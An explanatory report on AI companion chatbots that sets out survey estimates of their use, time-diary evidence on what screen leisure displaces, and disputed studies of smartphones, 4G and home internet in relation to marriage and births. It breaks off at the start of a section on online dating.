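# AI companions: their likely effects on dating, marriage and loneliness, and what they should optimize

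## What AI companions are and who uses them

AI companions are chatbots that people use for friendship, emotional support or romance. Some companies sell chatbots for this purpose. Replika, one of the best known, gives each user a character to talk to and keep up a relationship with. Other people use a general assistant such as ChatGPT for company, though they may have first used it for a practical task, such as writing a cover letter.

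Arguments about AI companions involve two questions, one factual and one about design. The first is how companions affect dating, marriage and loneliness, and in particular whether their users end up with fewer human ties, more, or about as many as they would have had anyway. The second is what companies should design companions to achieve, given that the same user may want soothing company tonight and a spouse in five years. The answers depend on each other. A chatbot trained to keep its user talking and one trained to help its user make friends could have opposite effects on the same lonely person.

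### Companion apps and general assistants

Definitions of AI companions differ on whether a product must be designed for companionship. *Me Myself and AI* (2025), by the Autonomy Institute, a British think tank, describes them as digital personas that simulate social relationships through continuing, personal interaction. This limits the term to products made for companionship, as does a US Senate bill on children and chatbots (text reproduced by Bill Sponsor). All Tech Is Human's *AI Companions* includes any system "designed or utilized" for companionship, which better fits how people use AI.

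The best evidence on which chatbots people use for social or personal purposes is *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey of 1,000 such users in the United States by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center. In the previous six months, 83% of them had used ChatGPT and 8% had used Character.AI, an app for talking with invented characters. ChatGPT was the most-used chatbot for 54% and Character.AI for 1%, according to the survey's full tables (Rainie and Husser, 2026). These figures count every kind of use, so part of ChatGPT's lead comes from tasks such as finding recipes and doing homework. Even so, companion apps are clearly a minority choice among American adults who use AI for social or personal purposes. Worldwide, users had downloaded companion apps 220 million times by July 2025, according to Legis1, though one person may download several and soon delete them.

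*Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (Lee, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) examines people who have romances or close friendships with general assistants. Much of its material came from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum with more than 75,000 members, where most of the partners discussed run on ChatGPT. Five of the 13 people interviewed also had a human partner, so AI companions are not used only by single people. Interviewees found that company changes, such as a new model or safety rule, disrupted their relationships more than the opinions of friends or the public did. Axios reported in *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* that the makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not design them as companions and describe such use as rare.

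Four features make it possible to form a bond with a chatbot. The first is a persona, a written description of a name, a temperament and perhaps a shared history, which gives the chatbot a stable character. Among the Americans in the Elon survey, 19% had named their chatbot and 16% had given it a gender. The second is memory. The product stores facts from earlier conversations and feeds them back to the model, so the chatbot can ask how Tuesday's job interview went. The third is that the chatbot is available at any hour. The fourth is that it makes no demands in return. Users don't have to comfort it after a bad day or help it move house, and they can talk about the same ex-boyfriend as often as they like.

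Two respondents to the Imagining the Digital Future Center compared relationships with AI to friendship. One said that AI is "endlessly patient and always polite", but the other saw something missing: "Giving to others is a very important element in real relationships." The American Institute for Boys and Men (AIBM, 2025) warns that the features that make companions feel supportive, such as responsiveness, memory and prompts towards intimacy, could also crowd out practice with real people.

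### How many people use them

Published estimates run from 4% of adults to nearly 80% of young adults. Most of that spread comes from the wording of the question.

Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center in February 2026. They report in *Americans and AI 2026* that one in ten used chatbots for emotional support or advice. The accompanying chart, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, puts the share using them for companionship at 4%. Three months later, the Elon survey classed 27% of internet-using adults as "AI companion users", but it counted anyone who reported at least one of seven uses in the past six months. Amusement was one of the seven, so people who had used AI only for amusement were included.

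The two surveys agree much better when their percentages describe similar groups. Of the companion users in Rainie and Husser's tables, 66% had used AI to entertain themselves, 32% to discuss feelings, 20% when lonely and 9% for romantic chat. Companion users make up 27% of internet-using adults, so about 9% of all internet-using adults discuss feelings with a chatbot, 5% turn to one when lonely and between 2% and 3% use one for romantic chat. The first two figures are close to Pew's 10% and 4%.

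The comparison uses two surveys with the same age bands, one of them reported in Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*.

| Age | Emotional support or advice (Pew Research Center) | Companionship (Pew Research Center) | Any of seven social or personal uses, internet users only (Rainie and Husser) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 20% | 7% | 36% |
| 30–49 | 13% | 6% | 38% |
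| 50–64 | 4% | 2% | 17% |
| 65 and over | 2% | 1% | 14% |

Using AI for companionship is about as common among people in their thirties and forties as among those in their twenties, and declines after 50. Most users are therefore at an age when people are looking for a partner or living with one.

Differences between the sexes are small. Gottfried and colleagues found no difference in using AI for companionship, though women were slightly more likely to seek emotional support. Rainie and Husser classed 30% of men and 24% of women as companion users. Within that group, women were more likely to discuss their feelings (37% against 28%), while men were more likely to turn to AI when lonely (23% against 17%) or for romantic chat (11% against 6%). The romantic figures are based on about 90 people, so the gap is uncertain. Lee and colleagues interviewed 13 people, 11 of them women, but most were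 recruited through online communities, including one with "boyfriend" in its name, so the sample can't show who uses companions in general.

Many more people have tried an AI companion than have felt attached to one. Walter Pasquarelli, an independent researcher, surveyed people in the United States and Britain, and nearly 80% of those aged 18 to 34 reported some experience with chatbots for companionship. Under 10% of those aged 25 to 34 had felt an emotional bond, according to Axios, and no other age group had a higher rate. The age bands do not quite match, but the figures imply that roughly one in eight, at most, of the young adults who had tried companionship had become attached. Verasight's *Almost no one has bonded emotionally with an AI chatbot* reports that 6% of American adults had ever felt an emotional or romantic connection as of November 2025. The Elon survey implies a figure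 nearer 10%, since 36% of its companion users agreed that they felt emotionally connected to at least one AI tool. Some of the difference may arise because agreeing with a mild statement on a scale is easier than answering yes to a blunt question.

Estimates of romantic use also depend on the time period and the definition. One in five Americans has ever interacted with AI that simulates a romantic partner, according to The Star's *Lonely?* (2026), while the Elon survey found that 2% to 3% had used AI for romantic chat in the previous six months. The larger figure includes people who tried it only once. *Counterfeit Connections*, from the Wheatley Institute at Brigham Young University, uses a broader category that includes AI-generated images designed to arouse romantic or sexual interest, even if no conversation takes place.

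Brookings' *Should you have an AI companion* (2025) cites a survey by Common Sense Media, a children's media charity, in which 52% of American teenagers reported using AI companions regularly. When Pew asked teenagers about specific purposes, smaller shares said they used AI for casual conversation (16%) and for emotional support or advice (12%), as Silberling reported in *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support* (2026).

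People may also misdescribe their own use. Shimabukuro (2026), in a review of the Elon survey, describes a Stanford study of Character.AI in which fewer than 12% of users named companionship as their main reason for using it. Yet more than 80% of the conversations users donated involved seeking emotional or social support. Only 237 of the 1,131 users donated any, and they may not be typical. Still, the gap is a reason to treat Pew's 4% as a low estimate for adults, and to use about one in twenty as a working figure for regular companionship, broadly defined.

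### The Gallup study of young people

The largest international survey, from November 2026, was by Gallup with the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital and covered more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that a third had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (Crossmap News, 2026) describes a September survey in 11 countries by Young Life, a Christian youth organization, in which just over a third had an AI companion. Most of those users said they could open up to the chatbot more easily than to some friends or family members.

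These international figures are a poor guide to American ones, because young people in the United States, Britain and Canada showed the least interest in AI of any in Gallup's study. Ratings of the relationship also varied by country. Almost half of Australians with an AI friend rated the relationship's quality highly, compared with 12% in Poland.

About 93% of Gallup's respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, and 33% used AI companions. Even if everyone in the remaining 7% used a companion, the other 26 percentage points of users would have a strong friendship. At least three quarters of young companion users therefore have such a friend, so most are not using companions as a last resort because they have no friends.

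Companion users nonetheless reported more loneliness than others. Gallup's researchers could not tell whether loneliness leads young people to AI, whether AI affects their social lives, or whether something else explains both.

### Selection, displacement, complement and engagement

Selection is a difference between users and non-users that existed before use began. For example, a student who downloads a companion during a bad first term may already have been lonely. A Turkish survey of 1,009 people aged 18 to 29 is consistent with this explanation. According to Üsküdar University, 27% of respondents put questions to ChatGPT when they felt lonely or did not want to talk to anyone, compared with 35% of those who were often lonely. But a single survey taken at one time cannot rule out that use increases loneliness.

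Displacement means that companion use takes the place of time or effort that would have gone to people. For example, a woman who used to ring her sister after work now tells a chatbot about her day and talks to her sister less. If she would otherwise have spent that time watching television, it isn't displacement. Displacement can also happen without any feeling for the software, as when a man asks ChatGPT how to fix a dripping tap instead of ringing his father. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis in which only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concerned relationships or personal reflection, so any displacement by general assistants may come mostly from practical questions like his.

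A use of AI is a complement when it makes human relationships more likely or better, as when someone rehearses asking a colleague to dinner with it and then asks the colleague. Axios describes a Stanford study in which autistic adults practised conversation with a chatbot named Noora and gained empathy skills that carried over to real encounters. In the Elon survey, 53% of companion users turn to AI for advice on difficult situations with other people. The same person can use AI as both a complement and a substitute, for example by taking its advice about a quarrel with a friend but also using it to avoid that friend.

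Engagement is how much people use a product, measured in minutes, messages, return visits or renewed subscriptions. Suppose one man talks to his companion for two hours every night, while another uses it twice to prepare an apology to his brother, makes the apology and never opens the app again. The first man is far more engaged, but we cannot tell from usage data which of them the product served better. Similarly, the maker of ElliQ, a companion robot for older adults, reports an average of 50 interactions a day per user, but that figure does not measure whether anyone called a friend after the robot reminded them to.

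There is still little evidence to distinguish between these possibilities. In *AI Chatbots as Companions*, an August overview for the US Congress, Greene-Sanders (2026) noted that much of what is known comes from short-term studies or company disclosures.

### Loneliness and being alone

Loneliness is the feeling that one's relationships fall short of what one wants, which is different from being alone. A widower may spend most of the week by himself and be content, while a student in a crowded hall of residence may be lonely. The Turkish survey found that people with many friends can still be lonely.

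Researchers measure loneliness by asking people about it, and the results depend on the question. Gallup asks whether people felt lonely during a lot of the previous day. By that measure, 18% of Americans and 25% of American men aged 15 to 34 were lonely, according to Mahoning Matters. In a separate survey, Gallup and Meta asked how lonely people feel in general, and nearly one in four worldwide answered "very" or "fairly", as ConsumerAffairs reported in *Gallup survey finds global 'loneliness epidemic'*. Academic studies often use a scale that avoids the word "lonely", since some people will not admit to being lonely. On the short form of the UCLA Loneliness Scale, people rate from 1 to 3 how often they lack companionship, feel left out and feel isolated, and researchers add up the three scores.

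Social contact needs to be measured separately from loneliness, because the two can move in different directions. An AI companion that eased a single person's loneliness every evening but added no social contact would improve their score on a loneliness scale without bringing them closer to meeting anyone. A time diary, which records everything a person did in one day and who was present, measures contact well. Zhao and colleagues more simply tracked how many people their participants saw in person and how long they spent socializing, and measured loneliness separately.

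## Working out what companion time replaces

Whether an AI companion reduces human contact depends on what its user would otherwise have done. Time diaries do not yet show this for companions, but they do show what people gave up as games and leisure computing grew, which provides a starting estimate.

### How a time diary works

The main American source is the American Time Use Survey, which began in 2003. An interviewer telephones one person aged 15 or over in each chosen household and goes through the previous day with them, activity by activity, from 4 a.m. to 4 a.m. The survey assigns each person a day of the week in advance, so people can't choose to describe a more sociable one. The person says how long each activity lasted, where they were and who was with them, though interviewers skip the last two questions for sleep and grooming. Coders give each activity a six-digit code. About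 6,100 people took part in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026).

The alternative is to ask people how many hours they spend with friends in a usual week. They have to decide what counts as time with friends, remember the occasions and work out an average. Some will round up to avoid sounding lonely. They can more easily remember what they did after dinner yesterday. A diary also has to add up to 24 hours, so anyone who exaggerates one activity must shorten another. This makes diaries well suited to studying displacement, because an extra half hour of one activity always appears as half an hour less of others.

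The main weakness of time diaries is that each person describes only one day, so they are much better at describing groups than individuals. In 2025, 30% of people socialized as a main activity on their diary day, for an average of 1.9 hours. The published average of 35 minutes counts the other 70% as zero. A woman who sees her friends every Saturday will seem to have no social life if the interviewer asks about a Tuesday. Aguiar, Bils and colleagues dealt with this in *Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men* (2020) by averaging the diaries of similar people.

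### Less socializing and more screen time

*Wide and Shallow* (Hudson and Moscoso Boedo, 2026) tracks time use across 252,808 diary days from 2003 to 2024. Among people aged 15 and over, in-person socializing fell from 40.6 to 31.8 minutes a day, while games and leisure computing rose from 17.6 to 34.0 minutes. Among 15- to 24-year-olds, socializing fell from 53 to 35 minutes, and games and computing rose from 36 to 67. Games and computing also rose from 16 to 50 minutes among 25- to 34-year-olds, the ages at which many people look for a partner or start a family.

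The category for in-person socializing excludes phone calls and texts, so the figures show that people see each other less, but not whether they have less contact overall. The category for games includes cards and board games, and Aguiar and colleagues acknowledge that the increase they found could have come from board games such as Scrabble.

The newest results cover 2025, but they can't extend Hudson and Moscoso Boedo's series because they use a wider definition of socializing that includes parties and other social events. By this definition, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2025) reported that Americans socialized for 43 minutes a day in 2014 and 35 in 2024. The figure was 35 again in 2025. *Americans of all ages are spending less time socializing* (Pandey, 2026) reports a fall from 45 minutes to 35 over 20 years. Time spent on games and leisure computing rose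 from 34 minutes a day in 2024 to 37 in 2025.

The 2025 figure for socializing may be slightly too high. A government shutdown stopped the interviews, so there are no diaries for September 30 to November 11. The Bureau used diaries from the rest of the quarter, which includes Thanksgiving and Christmas, to represent the missing weeks. People socialized for 41 minutes a day in that quarter, compared with 32 to 35 in the other three, so the true average for the year may be a minute or two lower.

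To see where the new screen time came from, we need to account for the whole day, because television, work and sleep changed as well as socializing. Socializing fell by 8.8 minutes while screen time rose by 16.4, but we can't conclude from these two long-run trends alone that over half of the new screen time came out of socializing.

### A full-day budget for young single men

*Disengaged* (Hudson and Moscoso Boedo, 2026) draws up such a budget for Americans aged 21 to 30 who were not in education, comparing their average day in 2003–07, before most people had smartphones, with their average day in 2015–19. Screen leisure, meaning games and leisure computing, grew most among single men. The table shows the changes for single men without a four-year degree and also gives each loss as a share of all the time lost.

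| Activity | Change in minutes a day | Share of time lost |
|---|---|---|
| Screen leisure | +35 | |
| Sleep and personal care | +22 | |
| Television | −26 | 46% |
| In-person socializing | −11 | 19% |
| Market work (paid work) | −4 | 7% |
| Phone calls | 0 | 0% |
| All other activities | −16 | 28% |

The gains and losses each total 57 minutes. Television accounted for the most time, and men spent 34 of the 35 extra minutes of screen leisure alone. The later period ends in 2019, before ChatGPT was released. Replika and a few other companion apps already existed, but too few people used them to explain more than a tiny part of these changes.

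The budget rests on 1,446 diaries from the earlier period and 959 from the later one, so any row could plausibly be off by several minutes. "Single" means that no spouse lives in the household, so it includes men living with a girlfriend. The extra sleep may be partly an artefact of the time-diary survey. Aguiar and colleagues point to a national health survey in which sleep among people of working age did not increase over a similar period.

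Hudson and Moscoso Boedo also measured leisure time with friends, which fell by 20 minutes a day for the same men. This overlaps with the 11 minutes of lost socializing, so the two figures shouldn't be added. The budget classifies time by activity, while the friends measure counts any leisure activity with a friend present. A lost evening of talking with a friend therefore appears in both measures, as does a lost evening of watching football together, which the budget records as television. The larger drop in time with friends suggests that the socializing row understates how much company these men lost, since some of the television they gave up was probably watched with friends.

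### Whether screens also drew men away from work

Aguiar and colleagues argue that better games and computers led young men to work less. But working less could also lead to more gaming, since a man who loses his job has more free time. To separate the two effects, they compared groups of young men whose leisure had changed by different amounts, for instance because the Great Recession hit some states and industries harder than others. When young men's total leisure rose by 1%, their leisure computing rose by about 2.5%, so their extra leisure could explain only a little over a third of the growth in computing. The researchers attribute the rest to better technology, and estimate that it reduced young men's working hours by 2.2% between 2004 and 2017, nearly half of the fall recorded in the diaries.

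Hudson and Moscoso Boedo disagree, arguing that average work hours fell largely because fewer young men were married, and married men work more than single men. In their time budget, the men whose screen time grew most worked only 4 minutes less a day, out of about 280.

The figures are closer than this disagreement suggests. Aguiar and colleagues' estimate of a 2.2% cut in a 280-minute working day is about 6 minutes, and Hudson and Moscoso Boedo found a fall of 4. With fewer than 1,000 diaries in the later period, Hudson and Moscoso Boedo's sample is too small to distinguish a loss of 6 minutes from no loss. Their results give good reason to doubt that screens took much time from work, but they don't refute the smaller effect. On either account, most of the new screen time came from other leisure.

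### From the budget to an estimate for companions

A diversion share is the fraction of a new activity's time that came from a given older one. The budget gives two possible shares for socializing, depending on where the lost time went. If screens and sleep took time from the shrinking activities in the same proportions, socializing supplied 11 of the 57 minutes they gained, or 19%. If all the lost socializing time went to screens, it supplied 11 of the 35 minutes screens gained, or 31%.

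Suppose a single man starts talking to a companion for 30 minutes a day. If the old pattern held, he would spend about 6 fewer minutes a day with people at a share of 19%, and about 9 fewer at 31%. Over a year that comes to 35 to 57 hours, or perhaps a dozen or more evenings out.

Other groups and measures give different answers. In *Wide and Shallow*, the socializing that people aged 15 to 24 lost equaled 58% of the screen time they gained, or 17 minutes out of 30. Aguiar and colleagues found that among all men aged 21 to 30, including married men and graduates, leisure computing rose by 2.7 hours a week and socializing fell by 0.2, which gives 7%, or 2 minutes out of 30. Their figure for socializing is so imprecise that the true share could be anywhere from zero to more than a third. The estimate of 6 to 9 minutes is therefore a reasonable starting point within a range of roughly 2 to 17.

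### What could make the estimate wrong

The calculation assumes that screens caused the fall in socializing, but the diaries show only that the two changes happened over the same period. The diaries also came from different people in 2003–07 and 2015–19. The results for women give reason to doubt the assumption, because single women without a degree gained only 8 minutes of screen leisure but lost 10 minutes of socializing. Even if every added screen minute had replaced time with people, 2 minutes of the loss would remain unexplained.

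Something else must therefore have reduced women's socializing, and it may have reduced men's too. Compared with these women, the men in the budget gained 27 more minutes of screen leisure but lost only 1 more minute of socializing. If men's socializing would otherwise have changed as much as women's, the diversion share would be about 4%, and 30 minutes with a companion would replace about 1 minute with people. This comparison is rough because smartphones may have changed women's social lives in ways that screen minutes don't reflect. Studies that use the uneven spread of mobile internet test causation better.

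AI companions may also replace different activities than earlier screen leisure did. Someone who already spends the evening on a phone may talk to a companion instead of scrolling through Instagram or playing a game, and then loses almost no human contact. But a companion offers conversation and sympathy, which people also seek from friends, so it could be a closer substitute for company than a video game is, and the estimate would then be too low. Diaries from before 2020 can't show which of these matters more.

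Much companion use may not replace any activity. Apart from childcare, the survey records only the main activity at each moment, so if someone messages a companion while watching television, the diary shows only television. An app might log an hour of use that its user fitted into bus rides and cooking, and multiplying that hour by a diversion share would exaggerate the loss. Harm can also go unrecorded, because if a man messages his companion throughout dinner with his wife, his diary shows only a meal with her.

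The survey has no separate code for companions either. The leisure section of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' code list, *ATUS 2025 Lexicon*, does not mention chatbots. Its nearest example is taking part in a chat room, which counts as leisure computing. The bureau also tells coders to use that category when people can't or won't say why they were using a computer. Most companion conversations probably end up there. The category averaged 13 minutes a day in 2025, according to PPC Land's *VAB finds video holds 51% of US leisure time*, but it also includes social media and web browsing, so a rise would not show that companion use had grown. Conversations that people describe as "texting" may be counted under telephone calls and mail instead.

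No federal survey yet links AI use to a full record of a day, but one may soon. In July 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) asked for comments on AI questions to accompany the American Time Use Survey diary. The bureau plans to ask them for two years from January 2027, though it still needed clearance from the White House budget office when FedScoop's *Labor seeks public feedback ahead of nationwide AI survey launch* (2026) appeared. According to the text quoted in the District of Columbia Sociological Society's *Comment on changes to American Time Use Survey* (2026), the questions would cover whether people use AI, what they use it for and how this relates to the rest of their day.

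The new questions will help most if they separate using AI for companionship from using it for tasks such as homework and recipes. Even then, if one person in twenty uses AI for companionship, a sample of 6,100 a year would include only about 600 such users over two years, and far fewer who are young and single. Comparing their days with other people's could also mislead, because people who already spend little time with others may be more likely to take up a companion.

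## What earlier technologies did to dating, marriage and births

Time diaries cannot show whether screens caused people to see less of one another, because most people got smartphones within the same few years. Economists get around this by studying places or groups that got a technology earlier than others for reasons unrelated to dating, marriage or births. If births or marriages fell first where the technology arrived first, the technology is more likely to be a cause.

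Several earlier technologies could affect relationships in ways similar to AI companions, though none is quite like one. Smartphones and social media fill time that people might have spent together. Pornography is a private substitute for part of what a partner provides. Dating apps change how people search for partners. A result for one of these technologies is a useful guide to companions only if the study made a fair comparison and companions share whatever produced the result. For example, births can fall because of better contraception, which has little to do with time spent talking to a chatbot.

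### The iPhone and births

From June 2007 to February 2011, Americans could use an iPhone only with an AT&T contract, so people outside AT&T's mobile broadband coverage had little use for one. In *Is the iPhone Birth Control?*, Myers and Hooper (2026) compared 914 counties where AT&T's network covered more than 90% of residents with 1,399 counties where it covered less than 10%, leaving out the 794 in between.

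Over this period teenage births fell by 26.0% in treated counties and 13.8% in control counties. That difference alone is weak evidence of an iPhone effect, because 66% of people in the average treated county lived in urban areas, compared with 28% in the average control county, and urban birth rates might have fallen faster anyway. Myers and Hooper corrected for this in two ways. One method gives more weight to control counties that resemble the treated ones in racial make-up, urban population and voting. The other, synthetic difference-in-differences, weights control counties so that their birth rates before 2008 moved in parallel with those of treated counties, then measures how far the two groups diverged afterwards. The table gives the estimated effect of iPhone access on births in 2008–2011. Asterisks mark estimates that are not statistically significant.

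| Mother's age | Matching on county characteristics | Matching on earlier birth trends |
|---|---|---|
| 15–19 | −4.5% | −8.0% |
| 20–24 | −3.2% | −6.6% |
| 25–29 | −1.0%* | −1.3% |
| 30–34 | −2.7% | −3.6% |
| 35–39 | −1.4%* | −1.3% |
| 40–44 | −6.4%* | −2.5% |

Myers and Hooper also ran placebo tests, which repeat an analysis where the true effect should be zero. Verizon and Sprint had wide mobile coverage but no iPhone until 2011, and no other modern smartphone until late 2009. If births were falling faster in well-connected places for some other reason, they should have fallen faster in these carriers' areas too. They report no effect on births there at ages 15–24 in 2008 and 2009. By 2011, after both carriers had started selling Android phones, teenage births were about 3% lower in Verizon's areas and 8% lower in Sprint's.

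Myers and Hooper estimated the national figure by scaling the effect to each county's coverage and adding up the births. The birth rate fell by 6.2 per 1,000 women aged 15–44 between 2007 and 2011, and they attribute 2.1 to 3.2 of that fall, or 33–52%, to the iPhone. Among women under 30, the share is 20–35%. The overall share is higher because they estimate that births to women over 30 would have risen by about 4% without the iPhone, but these births rose by less than 1%.

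### Objections to the iPhone study

In *Did the iPhone Cause the Baby Bust?* (2026), the demographer Jennifer Dowd disputes both the comparison and the size of the effect. AT&T built its network where it expected to make money, so treated counties were richer as well as more urban, with a median household income of $74,000 against $56,300. The Great Recession began in December 2007, and the housing crash hit cities especially hard. If the recession reduced births more in cities, Myers and Hooper would count that as an effect of the iPhone. They do adjust for unemployment, poverty, income and house prices, but this may not be enough if the same economic shock affects births differently in cities and the countryside.

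Few counties without AT&T coverage were similar to the urban ones that had it. After Myers and Hooper weighted the control group to match on county characteristics, its 1,399 counties carried only as much information as 77 equally weighted ones. The second method avoids this problem, but it matches on just a few years of earlier births. National birth rates were fairly flat in those years, as Dowd points out, so many counties could look like a good match by chance.

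She also doubts that so few phones could have had so large an effect. In May 2011 only 12% of women and 13% of men aged 20–24 owned an iPhone. The first model cost $499, the App Store opened only in July 2008, and Instagram launched in October 2010. By Myers and Hooper's own calculation, births among couples in which at least one person had an iPhone would have to be 14–37% lower at ages 20–24 and 40–56% lower for teenagers. They reply in the paper that a phone also affects its owner's friends. If phone owners stop going to parties, there are fewer parties where people can meet. But that argument is least convincing for 2008, when hardly any teenagers had an iPhone and the second method already shows a drop in teenage births.

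The placebo tests also offer only limited reassurance. In five of the six age groups, the first method found a larger effect for fake launch dates before 2007 than for the first year after the real launch. Verizon's coverage predicted fewer births at ages 25–39 before Verizon sold any smartphones. Dowd reads the Sprint result at ages 20–24 as a significant fall too, though Myers and Hooper describe it as null. Tests on years before 2007 also cannot detect bias from the recession, because it had not yet begun.

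Six weeks after Dowd's post, Myers and Hooper restated their case, without naming her, in ProMarket's *America's Most Effective Birth Control Wasn't a Policy. It Was a Phone* (2026). They point out that births kept falling after the recession ended. This shows that the recession cannot explain the whole decline since 2007, but it could still explain why births fell faster in some counties than in others between 2008 and 2011. It would be more informative to test, as Dowd proposes, whether AT&T coverage also predicts foreclosures or drug overdoses, which the iPhone should not have affected.

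Even if the estimates are right, they are weak evidence about couples. The study cannot show whether women had fewer children or just had them later, as Marginal Revolution's *New paper on the iPhone and fertility* (2026) noted. The largest effects are among teenagers, whose births may have fallen for reasons unrelated to dating. In a national survey that Myers and Hooper cite, the share of women aged 15–19 who had had sex in the past month was 24% in 2002 and 25% in 2017–19, while the share using contraception the last time they had sex rose from 84% to 94%. Phones could have contributed to that rise by making information about contraception easier to find. At ages 25–34, when many Americans marry, the estimated effect on births is only 1–4%.

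### 4G coverage and marriage

Hudson and Moscoso Boedo, whose time-use figures appeared in the previous section, used the spread of 4G to study mobile internet's effect on marriage. 4G was the first mobile network fast enough for easy video, and it began reaching Americans in December 2010. Carriers built towers more slowly in rugged areas, where construction costs more. Women born in 1985 had reached 25 before 4G spread, while women born in 1995 spent all their years from 18 to 25 in the 4G era. If mobile internet discourages marriage, marriage should have fallen more between these two groups in flat counties than in rugged ones.

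Using data from 3,129 counties, Hudson and Moscoso Boedo estimate that full 4G coverage throughout ages 18–25 lowered the share of women who had ever married by 34 percentage points. About 56% of women born in 1985 had married by around age 25, compared with about 35% of those born in 1995 at a similar age. They attribute roughly four fifths of this 21-point fall to 4G.

An effect this large needs very strong evidence, and there are several reasons to doubt it. Rugged counties are poorer and less educated, and marriage among young women there may have changed for those reasons. Adjusting for education doesn't change the estimate, but when Hudson and Moscoso Boedo also adjust for poverty, it falls to about 30 points and is no longer statistically significant.

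The comparison also relies on only eleven birth years. A standard check on whether they provide enough independent variation gave a score of 0.8, when the usual minimum is 10. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo responded by creating 500 artificial data sets in which the method was certain to be valid, and all of them failed the check. Their method could therefore be sound despite its low score, but the simulations can't show that it is.

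Some of the missing marriages may still happen. American women now first marry at a median age of about 28, and women born in 1995 did not turn 30 until 2025. The study suggests that mobile internet may have delayed or prevented marriages, but its estimate of 34 points is too uncertain to use in a forecast.

Findings on home broadband conflict. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo's estimate for broadband is also about 34 points, but it disappears when they adjust for education. They conclude that it mixes the effect of broadband with other changes in rural areas. In 2015 the economist Andriana Bellou found that the spread of home broadband had instead raised marriage rates among Americans in their twenties. One possible reason is that early home internet helped people find partners but, unlike a phone, wasn't with them all day.

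### Close relationships as a stock

To explain why screens might affect marriage years later, Hudson and Moscoso Boedo built a model in which the depth of a person's relationships is a stock, like savings. Time together adds to it, and it shrinks if neglected:

D(t) = (1 − δ) × D(t−1) + h(t)

Here D is depth, h is time spent together in person during the year, and δ is the share of depth lost each year. They set δ at 15%, partly based on a study in which close friendships weakened by 15–20% a year without contact. At that rate, a friendship that got no time in person would lose half its depth in a little over four years.

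So small changes in the time someone spends with people affect their relationships slowly. Suppose a woman's relationships are steady, with new time just replacing what fades, and she then cuts her time with people by 10%. The depth of her relationships is 1.5% lower after one year and 5.6% lower after five, and it eventually settles 10% lower. If the model is right, a trial lasting a few weeks could detect a change in how someone spends their evenings, but it would miss nearly all of the effect on their relationships.

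The model then links depth to births through the formula b(D) = 1 − e^(−D/κ), where b is the chance of having a child in a given period and κ, set at 10, controls how quickly that chance levels off. Extra depth raises that chance much more for people with few close ties than for people with many. The model's average depth fell from 4.06 in 2007 to 3.18 in 2024. With those averages, the formula gives a fall of about 18% in the chance of a birth, close to the actual fall in the number of children per adult.

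As phones get better and cheaper, people in the model invest less time in relationships, because their free time becomes more enjoyable and an evening spent on a relationship means giving up more. Phone prices, adjusted for quality and wages, fell by 98.9% between 2003 and 2024. The number of children per adult aged 25–44 fell by 0.241 between 2007 and 2024. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo estimate that it would have ended 0.105 higher if the adjusted phone price had stayed at its 2007 level, so they attribute 43% of the decline in children per adult to phones getting better and cheaper after 2007. The model reproduces only a fraction of the fall in marriage.

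The 43% depends heavily on the model's assumptions that digital technology is the only source of change and that messages and video calls add nothing to depth. A couple who keep a long-distance relationship going by phone would contradict the second assumption. The model also predicts too fast a decline in fertility across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. It predicts a fall of 17.3% between 2007 and 2019, but the actual fall was 10.8%.

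Hudson and Moscoso Boedo also describe a rival model by the economist Kazuharu Yanagimoto, in which digital leisure reduces marriage by making single life more attractive. A single person can play games all evening without negotiating with a spouse. In economists' terms, games improve the outside option, which here is the single life a person compares with life with a possible partner. Fitted to Japan, Yanagimoto's model explains 21% of the decline in marriage and 73% of the decline in fertility.

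Hudson and Moscoso Boedo reject this as the main explanation because it predicts that married people would have less of every kind of leisure than similar unpartnered people, but they socialize in person slightly more. The difference is only about two minutes a day, though, which is weak evidence for choosing between two theories. The choice matters a great deal for AI companions. If relationships need time, the danger comes from long hours with a companion, but if the appeal of being single matters more, even 15 comforting minutes before bed could make someone less interested in dating.

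### Home internet, Facebook and pornography

Early findings about a new technology do not always last. *Marriage, Choice, and Couplehood in the Age of the Internet* (Rosenfeld, 2017) describes a study of 93 Pittsburgh families who first got home internet in 1995 and 1996. Over the next year or two, people who used it more talked less with their families and became lonelier and more depressed. When the researchers followed the same families for another year, most of these differences had disappeared. The original paper has been cited more than twice as often as the follow-up.

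The best test of whether social media displaces human company is an experiment by Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2020), which randomly assigned some people to deactivate Facebook for four weeks. Those who left Facebook spent more time socializing offline with friends and family, as Myers and Hooper note in their review. So at least some of the time people spend on Facebook would otherwise go to seeing others. But friends and family are people they already knew, and four weeks is too short to show whether leaving Facebook helps anyone meet a partner.

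We can learn less from pornography, though it may be the closest precedent for erotic chat with a companion. Myers and Hooper report that an index of American searches for "porn" rose from 40 to 86 between 2007 and 2011. Between 2000 and 2018, the share of people aged 30–34 who had watched an X-rated film in the past year rose from 30% to 52%. Over roughly the same years, the share of women aged 25–29 who had had sex in the past month fell from 75% to 61%. Pornography may have replaced sex with partners, but people may also have turned to it because they had no partner, and we can't distinguish these explanations using national trends.

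Dowd adds that people could already watch pornography on home computers before the iPhone, and that early mobile networks were too slow for much video. Pornography is therefore unlikely to explain differences between counties in 2008–2011, though it may have had an effect later.

### Online dating

Online dating is a different kind of precedent because it is meant to bring people together. *What Happens When Dating Goes Online?* (Ershov, Fong and Yildirim, 2026) studied American counties in two periods. In the desktop era, from 2002 to 2013, people used websites such as eHarmony, which asked new members 258 questions. In the mobile era, from 2017 to 2023, they mostly swiped through photographs.

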